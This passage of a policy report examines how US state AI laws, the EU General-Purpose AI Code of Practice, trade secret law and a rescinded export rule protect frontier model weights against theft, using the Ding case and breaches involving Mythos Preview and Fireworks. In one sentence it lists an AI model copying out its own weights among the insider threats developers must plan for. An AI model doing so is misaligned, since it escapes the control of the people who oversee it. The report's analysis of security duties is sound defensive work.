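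The required audit partly answers the complaint that developers assess themselves. An auditor could discover that a company promised two-person approval for access to weights but let some staff bypass it. However, the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, not whether the framework could stop a serious attacker. The audit also doesn't cover incident reporting, which is in a different section of the law.

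All three laws may not cover some of the most important models. Kaplan says most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, fall below the threshold. It is not public whether Mythos Preview was above it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition, and Kaplan's disclosure is a strong argument for doing so.

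### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to protect those models adequately against cyberattack and to report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how to do this. Signing is voluntary, and 29 companies had signed by February 2026, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026).

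The Code's security chapter, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, is more specific than the state laws about who might attack. Signatories must plan for outside groups with roughly the capability of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. That almost exactly matches RAND's OC3, so the minimum protection against outsiders is about SL3. Signatories must also plan for any other attackers they expect, given what their models can do, though the Code does not name nation-states.

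They must also plan for insiders, including senior researchers, spies who have got themselves hired, and an AI model that copies out its own weights. The Code is stricter on this point than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard of May 2025.

A company must protect a model's weights throughout the model's life cycle, until it publishes or securely deletes them. It can add measures in stages as the model becomes more capable, but it can't leave a dangerous checkpoint unprotected just because training hasn't finished. It must also keep protecting a model it has withdrawn from sale.

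A model is exempt from the security commitment if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This follows the same reasoning as the lead-time calculation, but the Code does not explain how to compare two models with different strengths. In the earlier example of a model finished six months before release, the duty clearly applies for the first ten months after the model is finished. For the next three months, downloadable models may be better in general but worse at hacking. The company should keep protecting its model during that time, because a criminal would want it for its hacking skill.

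Signatories must describe their security to the EU's AI Office in a report on each model, including how far it follows guidance such as RAND's. The report is due only when they put the model on the market, but they must start protecting it much earlier. If a company holds a model back for six months, the Office may therefore know little about how the company guards it during that time.

If a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights, the signatory must send a first report within five days of becoming aware of that involvement, even if no one was hurt. It must also report if it suspects that involvement is reasonably likely but has not confirmed it. It must then send further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

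The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion, hundreds of times the largest penalty for a single violation in the American states. The fines are for breaking the Act rather than the Code, but the Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, as it explains in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*. It still prefers to talk to companies first about how they comply, according to its guidance on the new powers.

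### Trade secrets and the Ding case

Trade secret law protects the owner's commercial interest rather than public safety. Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The weights of an unreleased frontier model easily meet the first condition. Offering access to the model through an endpoint does not end the protection, because customers see the model's answers rather than its weights.

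The owner's precautions only have to be reasonable, so a successful theft doesn't prove that the owner was careless. But if a company ignored its own published framework, a defendant would have a good argument that its precautions were not reasonable. The state laws and trade secret law could reinforce each other in this way.

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how the law applies to an insider. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, but contained no model weights. Ding copied text into a notes program on a work laptop and turned the notes into PDF files, which helped Ding avoid detection. While employed at Google, Ding was also working with two technology companies in China, including one Ding had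 founded.

Ding's lawyers argued that the files could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them. In January 2026 the jury rejected that argument and convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would do so. Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison and each espionage count up to 15.

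The conviction may deter other employees, but the uploads went on for about a year before Google discovered them. The case also depended on the defendant being in the United States. Prosecutors can charge hackers who work for a foreign state but will rarely get them into court.

Trade secret protection ends once the secret becomes generally known, so the law is most useful while few people have a copy of the weights. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court held that the information in a program for unlocking DVDs had probably lost its protection, because the program had spread across the internet by the time the owner sought an order against one of the people who had posted it. If someone put stolen weights on a torrent, as happened with LLaMA, the owner could still sue the thief but would soon have no trade secret to enforce against strangers who downloaded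 the file.

Trade secret law also allows reverse engineering and independent discovery, so a rival who works out the same training method this way has not misappropriated it, even if the owner loses its lead.

### The abandoned export rule

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of many models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In May, two days before companies had to start complying, the department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The June 2026 restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came instead from an order aimed at those two models.

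### Two breaches under these rules

The table shows how the rules would apply to breaches like those involving Mythos Preview and Fireworks if they happened in 2028 and the model's developer was large, had signed the Code and had trained the model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

| Rule | Outsiders use a withheld model through its endpoint | Someone takes part of a weights file, with no known harm |
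|---|---|---|
| State incident reports | Not required | Not required unless an injury follows |
| State frameworks | The developer must follow any endpoint controls it has promised | The developer must have followed its practices for protecting weights |
| EU security commitment | Applies, because it covers unauthorised access | Applies, unless a better model is free to download |
| EU report within five days | Doubtful | Probably required |
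| Trade secret claim | Doubtful if the outsiders got only answers | Strong against the thief |

In the endpoint case, the outsiders make a server use the weights but never see or copy them. That is probably not "access" to weights under the state laws, although none of them defines the word. If it is not, the developer would have nothing to report even if the outsiders used the model's answers to disable a hospital's computers and a patient died. The clause on catastrophic harm would not require a report either, because its threshold for deaths or damage is far higher, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acted without meaningful human supervision.

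The Code's reporting rule is also unclear about endpoints. Its definition of exfiltration covers access to weights or "associated assets", which may not include a running endpoint. The rule also covers other serious breaches, but the Code does not define how serious they must be. The intrusion would probably be at least a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. A near miss can oblige a signatory to update its report on a model, but a withheld model may not have a report yet.

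The EU rules may also not cover a model that nobody in Europe can use, since the AI Act generally applies to models on the European market. Giving one European partner a preview might be enough to bring the model under the rules. For Mythos Preview, the Commission had no power to enforce these rules in April 2026, and of the three state laws, only California's was in force.

Because the state laws define a model weight as a single number, taking even part of a file counts as exfiltration. But the reporting requirement also depends on an injury, which exfiltration alone doesn't cause. If someone used the copy to cause a death a year later, the developer would have to report only after it had learned enough to connect the death to the exfiltration. Without logs from the copy, it would often never learn of the connection.

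It is unclear, for two reasons, whether the theft of a model's weights requires a five-day report. First, the Code refers to breaches that the model's involvement "led to", which describes a model that breaks into a system better than a model that a person steals. But the Code also defines exfiltration to include access by any "unauthorised actor", so its drafters apparently meant to cover human thieves. Second, the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident overrides the Code's. The Act's definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. A theft that causes no further harm meets it only if losing the weights is serious harm to property. A developer would be wise to report anyway, since a late report could cost far more than an unnecessary one.

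The duties are harder to apply when a supplier holds the weights. Companies that only host other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Fireworks would therefore have no duty to report stolen weights under that law, even if someone had been hurt. The developer would have to report the theft, but its 72 hours to do so could not start until it learned of the incident. Fireworks took a month to go from saying it had "no evidence" of access to customers' models to confirming that access. A developer that gives an unreleased model to a supplier therefore needs a contract that requires much faster warning.

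It is less clear how the state laws apply to a customer that has retrained someone else's model. The laws count both the original training and any later retraining when measuring a model's size. A company that made a small change to a very large open-weight model might therefore have a frontier model, but the laws don't settle whether it has "trained" that model in the sense that would make it a frontier developer.
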